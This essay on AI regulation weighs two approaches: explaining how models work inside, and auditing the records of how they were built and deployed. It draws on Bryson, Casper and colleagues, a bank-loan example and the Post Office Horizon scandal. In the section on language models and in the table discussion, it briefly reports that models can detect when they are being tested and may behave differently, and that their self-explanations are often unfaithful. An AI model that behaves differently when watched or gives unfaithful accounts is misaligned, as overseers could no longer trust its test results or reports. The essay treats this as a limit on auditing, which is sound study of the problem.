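# Should AI regulators put explaining models first, or auditing how they are built and used?

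## What it means to explain a model and to audit how it was made

Governments set rules for the companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI), but officials checking whether companies obey them cannot examine everything about a system, so they have to decide where to start. They can examine how the model, the trained program at the core of the system, produces its outputs, or they can examine what people did, including what data they trained the model on and for what purpose, how they tested it, and what safeguards they put around it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019), in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, puts records of human actions first and the inner workings of models last. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who cannot examine a model's inner workings will miss too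 much.

Two invented cases illustrate the choice. In the first, a bank uses a model to estimate from a woman's details how likely she is to repay a loan, and refuses her the loan because the estimate is below its cut-off. In the second, a laboratory trains a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and releases it to the public. The bank's model produces one number about one person, who can complain, while the laboratory's will produce text for millions of people on almost any subject, and nobody can list in advance what they will ask.

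### From data to weights

Engineers build both models by the same basic procedure, which is easier to see at the bank. The bank's engineers gather records of past loans, showing what each borrower earned and owed and whether she repaid. They choose a form for the model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose a training objective, the measure that training adjusts the weights to improve. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice is a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. This penalty is larger when the model is more confident in a wrong prediction. If the model gave a borrower a 90 percent chance of repaying and she defaulted, it had given default a probability of 0.1, so the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it had given her a 60 percent chance of repaying, the penalty would have been −ln 0.4, or about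 0.9.

The weights start at arbitrary values. For every weight *w*, the training program works out how the average penalty *L* would change if that weight moved a little, and then shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the penalty changes with the weight, and η is a step size that the engineers pick. The program repeats this many times, until the penalty stops falling or the engineers stop it, and the result is a file of numbers.

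People chose the data, the objective, the form of the formula and when to stop, and the procedure then produced those numbers without anyone choosing them. Much of the argument over where regulators should look first is about this difference between what people decided and what the procedure produced.

Whether anyone can read the result depends on the formula. With six inputs and one weight for each, a loan officer can see that income counts for the applicant and existing debt counts against her. A neural network is harder to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how data pass through layers of simple connected nodes, with a weight setting the strength of each connection. In a network for recognising images, early layers may come to pick out edges without a programmer having written a rule for it, and deeper layers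 combine the edges into faces. A single weight in the middle of such a network means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on all the others.

A large language model has billions of weights and goes through several rounds of training. In pre-training, the model usually learns to predict the next piece of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward outputs that human raters prefer, or answers that a program verifies. Each round has its own data and objective, and often its own team making the decisions.

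### Secrecy and complexity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, gives three reasons a model can be opaque. A company or state may keep it secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and machine-learning methods can produce models that nobody can follow.

To tell secrecy from complexity, imagine that the company gives a well-qualified inspector everything it has, including the weights and the emails. Anything that then becomes clear had been secret, while anything that she and the company's own engineers still can't understand is complex. The bank may have bought its model from a supplier that guards it as a trade secret, so the bank's staff know little more than the applicant does. A court or regulator can fix that by ordering disclosure, but no order will make a network of a million weights easy to follow. Language models have both problems. According to the *International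 AI Safety Report 2026*, their inner workings remain poorly understood, and their developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

Confusing explaining a model with auditing how it was made helps people avoid questions they would rather not answer. "Nobody understands what goes on inside the network" may be true, but it doesn't answer a question about where the training data came from. The opposite mistake is to assume that publishing a system's details lets people understand it. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, discusses Twitter's publication of its "recommendation algorithm", which was roughly the system's structure without the trained weights. Readers learned that half of what a user saw came from accounts she followed, but they could not work out how the finished system would behave.

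Records can also be missing simply because nobody wrote them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers in a fast-moving industry often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### Four kinds of evidence

How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the company gives her. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, three of which matter most here. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study its outputs. With white-box access, she can also see the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes between input and output, and she can train the model further to see what changes. (Grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, lies in between.) Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, documents, training data, deployment details and the results of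 in-house tests. It is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor may have all the weights without having seen any of the company's documents.

A regulator can then ask for four things.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Access an auditor needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process record: documents and logs of who decided what in designing, training, testing, releasing and running a system | The developer, and the organisation that uses the model | Outside-the-box | What did people decide, on what grounds, and with what precautions? |
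| Input-output tests and operating logs | Anyone who can query the system runs the tests; the operator keeps the logs | Black-box for tests, outside-the-box for logs | What does the system do, and what did it do on a given day? |
| After-the-fact explanation of an output, from a separate method | Usually the operator or its supplier | Black-box for many methods, white-box for some | Why this output, and what would have changed it? |
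| Examination of internals | The developer's researchers, or outside specialists | White-box | What does the model represent and compute? |

The terms used in discussing how to explain and audit models are unsettled, so a minister who promises "transparency" could mean any of several things. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses "interpretability" for how a model works and "transparency" for how people design, test and govern it. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) calls a system "transparent" if its data or algorithm is at least partly open to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), reserves "transparency" for full public disclosure.

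"Explainability" has a somewhat more stable meaning. It is the degree to which someone can tell people, truthfully and in terms they can use, why a model produced an output. But official usage is broader. Mittelstadt reports that the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute list six kinds of explanation, covering the rationale for a decision, responsibility for the system, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. Only the rationale directly addresses why the model produced an output. A bank could provide most of the others from its process records.

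### The loan

An inspector would check the bank's process record to see which past loans the engineers used, what they counted as a default, who set the cut-off, and whether anyone compared results for women and men before launch and acted on what they found. The record would not settle how the model treats this particular applicant. Cen and colleagues point out that the same training data can produce either a discriminatory hiring model or a fair one, depending on what the developers do with it. The applicant may still want the record, since badly cleaned data or a crude objective would give her grounds to contest the refusal.

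To learn how the model behaves, the inspector can resubmit the application with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes. Bryson mentions the name "digital forensics" for this and gives the example of a loan applicant who wants to know whether being a little taller or younger would have helped. Cen and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. An inspector can learn a lot this way about a model with a few dozen inputs and one output, because they can easily run thousands of paired applications and compare the refusal rates.

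Testing the model cannot show what happened on the day of the refusal, however. The inspector needs the log, with the inputs the bank entered, the model version, the score, and the name of anyone who reviewed it. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the log will contain the mistake, and the inspector could not find it by analyzing the model. Explanation also depends on logs because, as Mittelstadt notes, nobody can compute an explanation later if nobody recorded the right data at the time.

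The applicant herself probably wants to know why. The bank can run a separate method on the finished model and give her a score for each input's influence. It can also build a simpler model that imitates the original for cases close to hers. Or it can offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. In a hypothetical example from Noema magazine's *AI Must Explain Itself*, an applicant learns that she would have got the loan on $1,000 a month instead of $750. When she asks what else she could do, she learns that paying off her two existing loans would be enough.

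Both answers could be true and still not show her whether a man with the same debts would have passed on $800. Noema similarly argues that without clear auditing requirements, people in her position will struggle to tell whether an explanation is accurate or masks a bias.

How hard it is to examine a model's internals depends on the kind of model the bank built. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, for instance a short table that awards points for income and deducts them for each existing loan. The inspector can read the table and do the sum without a separate method of explanation. With a neural network she needs specialist tools. One is a probe, a small second model that she trains to predict something, such as the applicant's sex, from the network's intermediate values. The probe may succeed even if the bank deleted sex from the inputs,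 because other inputs carry the same information. The Royal Society gives a similar example, in which postcodes correlate with ethnicity in tools for predicting reoffending. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether it affects the score. The inspector might settle that question faster by going back to paired applications.

### The language model

The laboratory's process record is far more extensive. Brundage and colleagues, who write about audits of the most advanced developers, list what an auditor might request: documents on training procedures, records of computing use, internal test results with their prompts and scoring rules, board minutes, approval emails, interviews with staff and executives, and casual conversations with employees. From these she could hope to learn what the laboratory filtered out of the training data, which behaviour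 it rewarded in post-training, what results it had said it would require before release, and who signed off if a result was bad.

Behavioural testing, by contrast, gets weaker. Casper and colleagues argue that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones are relevant, and that a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how they behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

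Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain an answer after the fact and get a fluent reason, but Casper and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that such reasons tend not to be faithful to the process that produced the answer. It is also less clear whom the explanation would serve than in the bank's case, which involves one applicant and one refusal. The laboratory has a stream of conversations, and the worry is often about what the model would do in a future one.

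That worry is the main reason for looking at the internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute. The hope is that someone who understood the computation could predict the network's behaviour on inputs nobody had tried. Auditors with white-box access can also use a blunter method, which is to train the model a little further and see whether abilities that the laboratory tried to remove come back.

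The public, however, uses more than the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The deployment layers are the parts around the model that affect safety. They include the instructions the laboratory puts before each conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model and how, logging, monitoring, and human review. Developers add these to safeguards from training so that one failure does less damage, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The bank also has at least one deployment layer, an employee who can overrule the score.

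These layers complicate every kind of evidence. When a chatbot declines to give instructions for making a poison, a tester with black-box access cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter that an engineer can switch off in a moment. An auditor who studies only the weights learns nothing about the filter. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone assesses one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the layers stay on the laboratory's servers, so an inspector who knows how well they work still knows little about what a stranger can do with the downloaded file.

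### Auditing the record

Companies write their own process records, so someone else has to check them. A process audit is an independent check of whether the record is accurate and whether the company took the precautions it wrote down. It can involve both verification and evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues distinguish. Verification confirms a specific claim. If the bank's file has an entry for a sex-bias test in March, the auditor finds the test, checks its date and perhaps runs it again. Evaluation takes a new measurement, such as a bias test the auditor designs herself. Companies also audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom share the results.

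Bryson described audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act as process audits in a keynote at the GOTO Copenhagen conference, covered in InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026). Auditors ask whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran, and how it knew the product was ready for release. In her account, nobody will audit what each neuron is doing. In practice, the line between auditing the process and examining the model is less sharp. An auditor checking whether a recorded test was sound may have to rerun it, which requires querying the model or occasionally inspecting its internals.

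### Three senses of priority

People who argue about what regulators should put first do not always mean the same thing by "first". They may mean what the law makes compulsory. Bryson addresses the question in this sense when she recommends that records of human actions be mandatory for commercial AI, but that vendors decide how far to explain how their models work.

They may instead mean where inspectors spend their limited time. An agency with a dozen inspectors and several hundred banks to watch won't read most of the paperwork the law requires banks to keep, so it must decide separately which paperwork to read.

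Or they may mean the evidence that must exist before a company may sell a system. Verma and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act sets this requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and carry a signed declaration and a CE label before going on the market. In certain cases an independent organisation carries out the assessment by examining the technical documentation and development procedures.

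Someone can rank internals low in one of these senses and high in another. A legislator might think the methods are too immature to require, yet want the agency's few specialists to spend most of their time studying the internals of the few most capable language models. Another might require every bank to explain every refusal, but expect inspectors to check the explanations only when complaints pile up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to the leading developers, including model internals, but they note that auditors typically get full white-box access only in the more demanding grades of audit, because it requires the strongest protection of intellectual property.

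Few people on either side want only one kind of evidence. Bryson writes of her own list that "none of these strategies should be seen as excluding the others". Casper and colleagues ask for documents and data as well as weights. Cen and colleagues would start with tests of the trained model and add carefully chosen access to the data and the training procedure. The two sides disagree about order and emphasis, meaning which evidence a regulator should demand, read or wait for when it cannot have all of it.

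## The argument that explaining internals should come last

Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. She wrote her 2019 blog post after watching a panel at the Tallinn Digital Summit, where the physicist Steve Hsu had claimed that deep explanation of a neural network is impossible because nobody knows what each weight does. Bryson let the fact stand. Her answer was "So what?", since a regulator would have no use for such an explanation. She gave the longer case that year in a chapter for an Oxford handbook, *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five premises run through the two pieces:

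1. Law can hold only people to account.
2. Building an AI system consists of human decisions, and people can record them.
3. Auditors of a company examine its accounts and procedures, never its employees' synapses.
4. Individual weights are the wrong level of detail for a regulator, as molecules are for someone laying a table.
5. A vendor who is liable for what its system does has reason enough to choose sensibly how readable to make it.

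From these she draws an order. Compulsory records of what people did come first, and she thinks the rest of the software industry should keep them too. Test queries and logs come second, and most commercial systems should provide for them. She thinks a driverless car should regularly overwrite its logs because they pick up personal data, while a tax or loan service might keep its logs for years. Explaining the inner workings comes last, and she leaves that to vendors "and their lawyers".

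Someone could agree that only people answer to the law and that people can keep records, yet still want regulators to examine a model's internals early. Those two points support demanding records, but they don't show that explaining internals should come last. For that, Bryson needs the arguments about the bank, the table and the vendor's liability, which are easier to attack.

### Answering for a machine

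Bryson thinks law exists mainly to deter wrongdoing, and only secondarily to compensate victims. It deters people because prison takes away years of a short life and the good opinion of others. A programmer can't make a machine dread jail, even if she makes it print a plea to stay out. Bryson imagines a robot with a bomb, a camera and a timer, which blows itself up if it sees nobody for ten minutes. The robot might behave exactly as it did before someone fitted the bomb, even though an onlooker might suppose that it fears solitude more than any human does. Companies are legal persons, but she argues that this works only where the people in control suffer when the company does wrong. A machine that was itself held liable would be "the ultimate shell company", so whoever chose to let it run by itself has to face the fine or prison sentence.

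Even if all of this is true, courts and officials still need to know about the model. A court deciding whether someone was at fault often asks what that person could have foreseen, and for a laboratory that depends partly on what its engineers would have found if they had looked inside the model. Officials also have to stop the harm from happening again, and a penalty doesn't show what to fix in the model, just as fining a carmaker for failed brakes doesn't identify the part to replace.

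Bryson's work supports a good reply, though she doesn't put it in quite these terms. Her chapter suggests that the law treat a lack of care over accountability as negligence. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2023) she adds that, under product law, each industry largely works out for itself what counts as good practice. So if examining internals becomes an ordinary precaution, a developer who skips it is negligent, and an auditor can see from the records that the developer skipped it. Regulators would not have to order anyone to explain a network. But they would have to wait for the industry to raise its own standard, which it may do only after something has gone badly wrong.

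The claim that people can record how they built a system is harder to fault. According to Bryson, these decisions include which data and learning algorithm to use, when the model has trained enough for release, how testing will detect that point, and whether testing continues if the system keeps learning in use. She says developers can easily document all of them. Officials can then check the documents before licensing a product, after a complaint or on a routine visit. Training automates part of the design, but Bryson considers the result no less designed.

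Bryson is right about the decisions, but a full record of them may not show what the model learned. An engineer can truthfully record training a model on ten years of loan files without knowing that it learned to use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Experiments with language models have also produced behaviour that nobody would have expected from the training record. Bryson would say that this is why she doesn't rely on records alone and also wants people to be able to test the finished system with varied inputs.

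### The bank's accounts

Bryson's best-known comparison is with a bank, whose auditors ask for the accounts and are not expected to map the brains of the staff. In the chapter, she says auditors look for an audit trail, or perhaps witnesses, to show that people followed the proper procedures. AI may leave fewer people who can testify, but it allows a standard of record-keeping that would be unbearably tedious on paper.

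Bryson anticipates the obvious objection that a court can question an employee. She replies that an accountant on the stand can give at best a simplified account of what went on in her head, and only if she understood it properly at the time, remembers it well and tells the truth. Engineers can already get something comparable by fitting a simpler model to a neural network.

That deals with what the accountant knows, but not with why she might be truthful. She can go to prison for perjury and lose her job for fraud. We can leave employees' synapses unexamined partly because we can threaten them with such penalties, and by Bryson's own account of punishment we can't do the same to a model. Bryson's best answer is to threaten the people responsible for the model instead. The bank's directors and the engineers who built the model can be called to testify, and they can't shift the blame to the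 model if the law refuses to treat it as a culprit.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that a ledger records individual transactions, which a training record does not. If a bank lent €10,000 on 3 March, the ledger has an entry for that loan, and an auditor can match it against the customer's own bank statement. A training record is more like the personnel file of the clerk who approved the loan, which lists the courses he took and the exams he passed. An auditor might want that file, but she wouldn't use it to check the loan book. The closest thing an AI system has to a ledger is its operating log. The comparison is therefore a better argument for logs than for the design records that Bryson would make compulsory first. It still gives no reason to move explaining internals up from the bottom of her list.

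Financial accounts also had to be made auditable. Verma and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, who in 1996 called an audit "an active process of making things auditable", which includes negotiating what will count as acceptable knowledge. This helps Bryson's case, because it suggests that legislators and engineers could work out proper records for AI as earlier generations did for money. But Verma and colleagues also quote a description of auditing as turning something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". People can be comfortable with tidy records that leave out what matters, and an AI company can get very good at producing whatever it knows its auditors will ask for.

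### What diners know about tables

Bryson thinks that worrying about a model's exact weights is a mistake, like worrying when laying a table that its molecules might let a plate fall through. In the chapter she adds that officials regulate bicycles in traffic without fully understanding the physics of torque. She is surely right about single weights, because a printout of a billion numbers would not help any regulator.

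However, diners can ignore the molecules in an oak table because other people have already established that it will hold. Carpenters know from long experience what oak will bear, and furniture makers load their tables until they break. When an aircraft part cracks, investigators do put the metal under a microscope. The bank's loan model is fairly similar to the oak table, since inspectors can test much of the range that matters. A new language model is not, because nobody has decades of experience with it and people often want to know how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tried.

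Bryson could answer that you can test a table's strength by putting weight on it, without knowing any chemistry. She says that where a system's output varies at random, statistics can give the probability of each outcome, and that courts already accept this kind of evidence about medical treatments. The medical comparison is strong, because doctors used some drugs successfully for decades before anyone knew how they worked. But a drug trial's results apply to later patients only if they resemble the patients in the trial. And unlike a drug, some language models can detect that they are being tested and could respond differently, so a good test score is weaker evidence about them than a good trial result is about a drug.

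The table argument also leaves out the levels between single weights and the whole system. Hsu's remark about knowing every weight was easy to rebut, but researchers who study internals mostly look for larger patterns, much as a metallurgist looks at grains and cracks instead of atoms. Experiments will have to show whether they can find patterns worth an official's time. Nothing Bryson says rules out that possibility, and she ends her post by remarking that although all models are wrong, some are far more useful to human reasoning than reality itself.

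### Who pays

Bryson argues that vendors who are held accountable for what their systems do can make their own informed trade-offs between transparency and performance. She and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin both doubt that there is much of a trade-off, but Rudin concludes instead that the law should require simple models for some high-stakes decisions. Bryson's argument works when vendors expect to pay for the harm they do, but often they don't expect to.

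Suppose that a system may cause a harm of size *H* with probability *p*, and that the victims trace the harm to its source and win in court a fraction *q* of the time. A company with assets *A* can't pay out more than *A*, so the damages it should expect are

expected damages = *q* × *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

A hypothetical start-up has €10 million in assets and a product that could do €500 million of damage. A more readable design would cut the probability of that damage from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is worth €5 million to society. It is worth only €100,000 to the start-up, which can lose no more than its €10 million. If victims' claims succeed one time in ten, that falls to €10,000, and a sensible vendor would pay no more than that for the better design.

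Liability for large harms to a few people is limited mainly by the defendant's assets, while liability for small harms to many people is limited by the chance that anyone sues. For example, an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly screens out may never learn that a model was involved, and even if she does, one lost interview is rarely worth a lawsuit.

In an interview with InfoQ, Bryson advised companies that build other people's AI into their products to sign contracts that pass damages back to the supplier, as car makers do, but she conceded that this may fail if the supplier can't pay. Legislators could also require insurance, or let officials fine a company for bad practice before anyone is harmed. These are sensible repairs, and the fines would rely on the compulsory records that Bryson already wants. But then regulators would be relying on inspection to keep vendors honest, and inspectors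 have their own interest in how readable the model is, which vendors have little reason to consider.

Enforcement also takes power. In the handbook chapter, Bryson writes that making AI accountable requires forces strong enough to counter those who want to escape the law, and that this probably won't happen without some progress in reducing the extreme concentration of wealth. The premise about vendors' incentives therefore depends on whether governments can stand up to the largest vendors.

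### Allies with other reasons

Several writers agree with Bryson that regulators should worry less about explaining models, though not always for her reasons. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), argued that no system is wholly inscrutable. Its makers built it for some purpose and judged it fit for some use, so people can always state what it is for and measure what it does, even if they can't follow the mechanism. He blamed much of the apparent mystery on the power of the organisations that own the systems. Kroll's view is close to Bryson's, but he puts more weight on whether the makers can justify their claim that the system is fit for its purpose, which a company could fail to do even with perfect records. His standard is easier to apply to the bank's model, which has one job, than to a chatbot, whose maker sells it for almost any purpose a customer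 can think of.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of an emergent order, a system that becomes organised without a central organiser, as a free market does. Ball admires the research into how neural networks work, but he expects limits to how far anyone can explain even a network much simpler than today's leading models. He doesn't regard this as a flaw in the networks. He thinks regulators who want a complete rational explanation are holding on to a twentieth-century ideal that we would do better to drop.

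Bryson can use Ball's conclusion only with care, because she rejects his starting point. In *Posts tagged Regulation and Digital Governance*, on her website, she refers to "the ongoing myth of AI as necessarily opaque" and insists that governments and AI systems are both products of design, so people can choose to design them for transparency. She does sound a little like Ball in the abstract of her Copenhagen keynote, *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025), where she says that far more complex human institutions function adequately although no individual understands them in every detail. But she concludes from this that AI companies should be held to ordinary standards of responsibility, while Ball concludes that we should expect less from explanation. If Ball is right that a trained network is more grown than built, a record of the builders' decisions will also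 contain less of what matters than Bryson supposes.

Sarkar (2022) thinks that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, and that we may not get an explanation for every prediction from a model on the scale of a brain. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because people can make good use of a model even when both the model and their explanation of it are wrong. This is plausible for a translation tool, because its users soon notice when a sentence makes no sense. A loan applicant has no such check, and a wrong explanation could lead her to fix something that had nothing to do with the refusal.

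Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators should instead ask for validation, which is evidence, gathered both before and after release, that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They start with how well the product performs, whereas Bryson starts with how people behaved. The difference matters when a careful team builds a poor model or a careless team builds a good one by luck. However, validation needs a right answer to compare outputs with. The bank can wait to see who repays, but it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Much of what a chatbot writes has no agreed right answer. A model can also score well for a bad reason, such as a quirk in the test data that gives the answers away, and testers who check only the score may not find out until the quirk disappears.

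Another complaint is that critics ask more of machines than of people. The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that human decision-making is in some ways largely unknowable, and that most decisions made with generative AI can already meet the standard of explanation we expect of humans. *How might an AI explain itself*, on a New Zealand government website, compares asking a network for its weights with asking someone who ate an apple to report on their psychological processes. Bryson goes further and says that systems with AI are generally far less opaque than human reasoning. She is probably right about the bank's model, because it can be tested with thousands of paired applications, which no loan officer would tolerate.

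But one prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she sees, while a single model can repeat the same mistake at every branch on the same day, which is a reason to hold models to a somewhat higher standard. We also ask people in authority to account for their decisions, even though we don't examine their brains. A reader who commented on Bryson's 2019 post suggested that operators should have to justify their decisions on demand instead of explaining the reasoning that led to them, since people often can't explain their own reasoning. This would treat humans and machines alike, but it would also let a bank give respectable grounds for a refusal that was actually based on something else, which is what an applicant who suspects discrimination fears.

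### The Post Office

Britain has already had a disaster involving software that people could have read. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary code with no neural network. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, liable for the missing money. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Including cases brought by other authorities, more than 900 people were convicted.

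In *Bates v Post Office* (2019) the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but once the subpostmasters' side had it, their expert drew heavily on it and on Fujitsu's support tickets. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Bryson alludes to the scandal in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, citing Nick Wallis's book about it, as an injustice that people found extremely difficult to challenge until lives had been lost and people had spent years in jail.

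The Horizon case strongly supports her argument. The software would have met a legal requirement for code that an expert can follow, but its readability did not protect the subpostmasters. They went to prison because they lacked an error log and anyone at the Post Office willing to act on it, even though the people who knew about the bugs had recorded them.

That last fact is a problem for Bryson too, because it means keeping records was not enough. Someone outside the two companies needed the right to see them and a reason to look. English courts made matters worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so a defendant had to cast doubt on a system she could not examine.

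Horizon also weakens the comparison with the bank, because the accounts themselves were wrong. An auditor who asked only for the ledger would have sided with the Post Office. To find the error, someone had to work out how the software had calculated its balances. Fujitsu's engineers could do this by tracing a bug through the code and recording its cause. If a language model gives dangerous advice once in ten thousand conversations, its developer can log every incident and still not know the cause. The scandal is good evidence for checking first what people did and knew, but much weaker evidence that an inspector will never need to go further.

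### Checking the work

Bryson's more recent writing is mostly about how European law can put her order of priorities into practice. In her 2023 essay, she praised the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, for making companies adopt practices that officials can inspect now and then, before trouble as well as after it. The EU could never inspect every part of a company's AI processes, so companies consider and address their own risks and the EU is left to "check the work".

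Officials can only check as much as they have time to read. *Spamming the Regulator* (2023), which Bryson co-wrote, studied every complex merger case before the European Commission from 2005 to 2020. According to Bryson's summary, it found evidence that companies had begun to file large numbers of expert economic submissions as a lobbying strategy, which may have won some of them softer treatment than they deserved. An AI developer could do the same with technical documents.

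In *From Definition to Regulation*, a chapter in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), Bryson calls the EU's AI Act "beautifully boring" because, in her reading, it mainly confirms that digital products are products. She compares developers who say they can't answer for software built on other people's changing code to a builder who blames a collapsed bridge on bad concrete. They have to use fixed versions of that code, and if a product keeps learning after its sale, they have to guarantee that it will stay within the performance they promised. She reports that Meeri Haataja, who has run software companies, put the cost of complying with the Act at roughly €80,000 to €200,000 per company, compared with an American think tank's claim of about €2 million a year.

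She is less optimistic about enforcement, which she considers a big problem with the EU's data protection law, and she worries about whom the Commission is hiring to oversee AI. Since then, the EU has also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes. Auditing depends on the quality of the people who do it, and many of those who will check high-risk systems have not yet started.

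In other respects, Bryson has moved a little from her 2019 position. According to InfoQ, she said in the Copenhagen keynote that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job, and that a company shouldn't deliver a product if it can't tell whether the outputs are acceptable. In a paper with Chris Schmitz on AI in public administration, which she expected to appear in 2026, she asks that officials be able to verify that the AI systems they work with are functioning correctly. She also argues for meaningful human oversight of military AI in a chapter for a NATO series, summarised in Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026). A vendor that has to show that a simpler system wouldn't do, or that users can verify the one it sells, no longer has the free choice she used to offer, though it still doesn't have to explain a neural network weight by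 weight.

Bryson is firmest about the people whom automated decisions affect. In the 2025 chapter she recalls arguing on the phone for ninety minutes with a German official about whether machine learning differs from other software. She writes that she doesn't care if the decision system was built from "clockwork and hamsters", because a person who can't get a loan should receive enough explanation to make sure that nobody has violated her rights. The bank may find that explanation hard to give if the vendor chose a model that nobody can interpret.

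## What a person subject to an automated decision is owed

A woman refused a bank loan may want to correct a mistake in her file, persuade the bank to reconsider, or find out what to change before she applies elsewhere. She needs facts about her own case to do any of this. Hearing that the bank passed its audit helps her little, because auditors mostly study cases in bulk. If regulators put explanation last, she may never get the facts she needs, which is the strongest objection to Bryson's order of priorities.

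Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and enters a wrong figure for one in a hundred of them. It has judged a hundred people on false data, though an auditor could reasonably call that a good record. To find those people, the auditor would have to check every file against outside records. The applicants already know what they earn and owe, so they can find the mistakes themselves if the bank shows them the figures it used, and the regulator can learn from their complaints where to look. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used this kind of access to defend their rights, by requesting the data the company held on them.

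The objection is strongest against a regulator who uses Bryson's order of priorities to justify giving the applicant nothing. Bryson herself wants people in the applicant's position to get an explanation, and she puts only the model's inner workings last.

### Rights in Europe and the United States

The best-known rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Newer EU laws on consumer credit and AI add others. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on automated refusals, describes how the EU rights overlap. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s.

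| Provision | When it applies | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | A company collects her data from her (13) or from elsewhere (14) and uses it for decisions of the kind Article 22 covers | Notice of the automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and what it is likely to mean for her | In force; EU negotiating changes to the GDPR |
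| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | She asks the company | The same information, alongside her right to a copy of her data | As above |
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her | Freedom from such a decision, unless a contract with her makes it necessary, a law with safeguards authorises it, or she explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, she can also bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision | As above |
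| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check on her creditworthiness involves automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, which she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | Original start date 2 August 2026; practical effect uncertain |
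| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses her credit or takes certain other adverse action | The specific principal reasons, or notice that she may ask for them | In force |

A company gives notice under Article 13 of the GDPR when it collects a person's data, before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system in general. The person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision. Scholars argued for years over whether Article 15 entitled the person to an explanation of their own case, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself.

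Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a credit agency could say that it merely supplied a score and the lender made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids the problem because it requires only that automated processing be involved.

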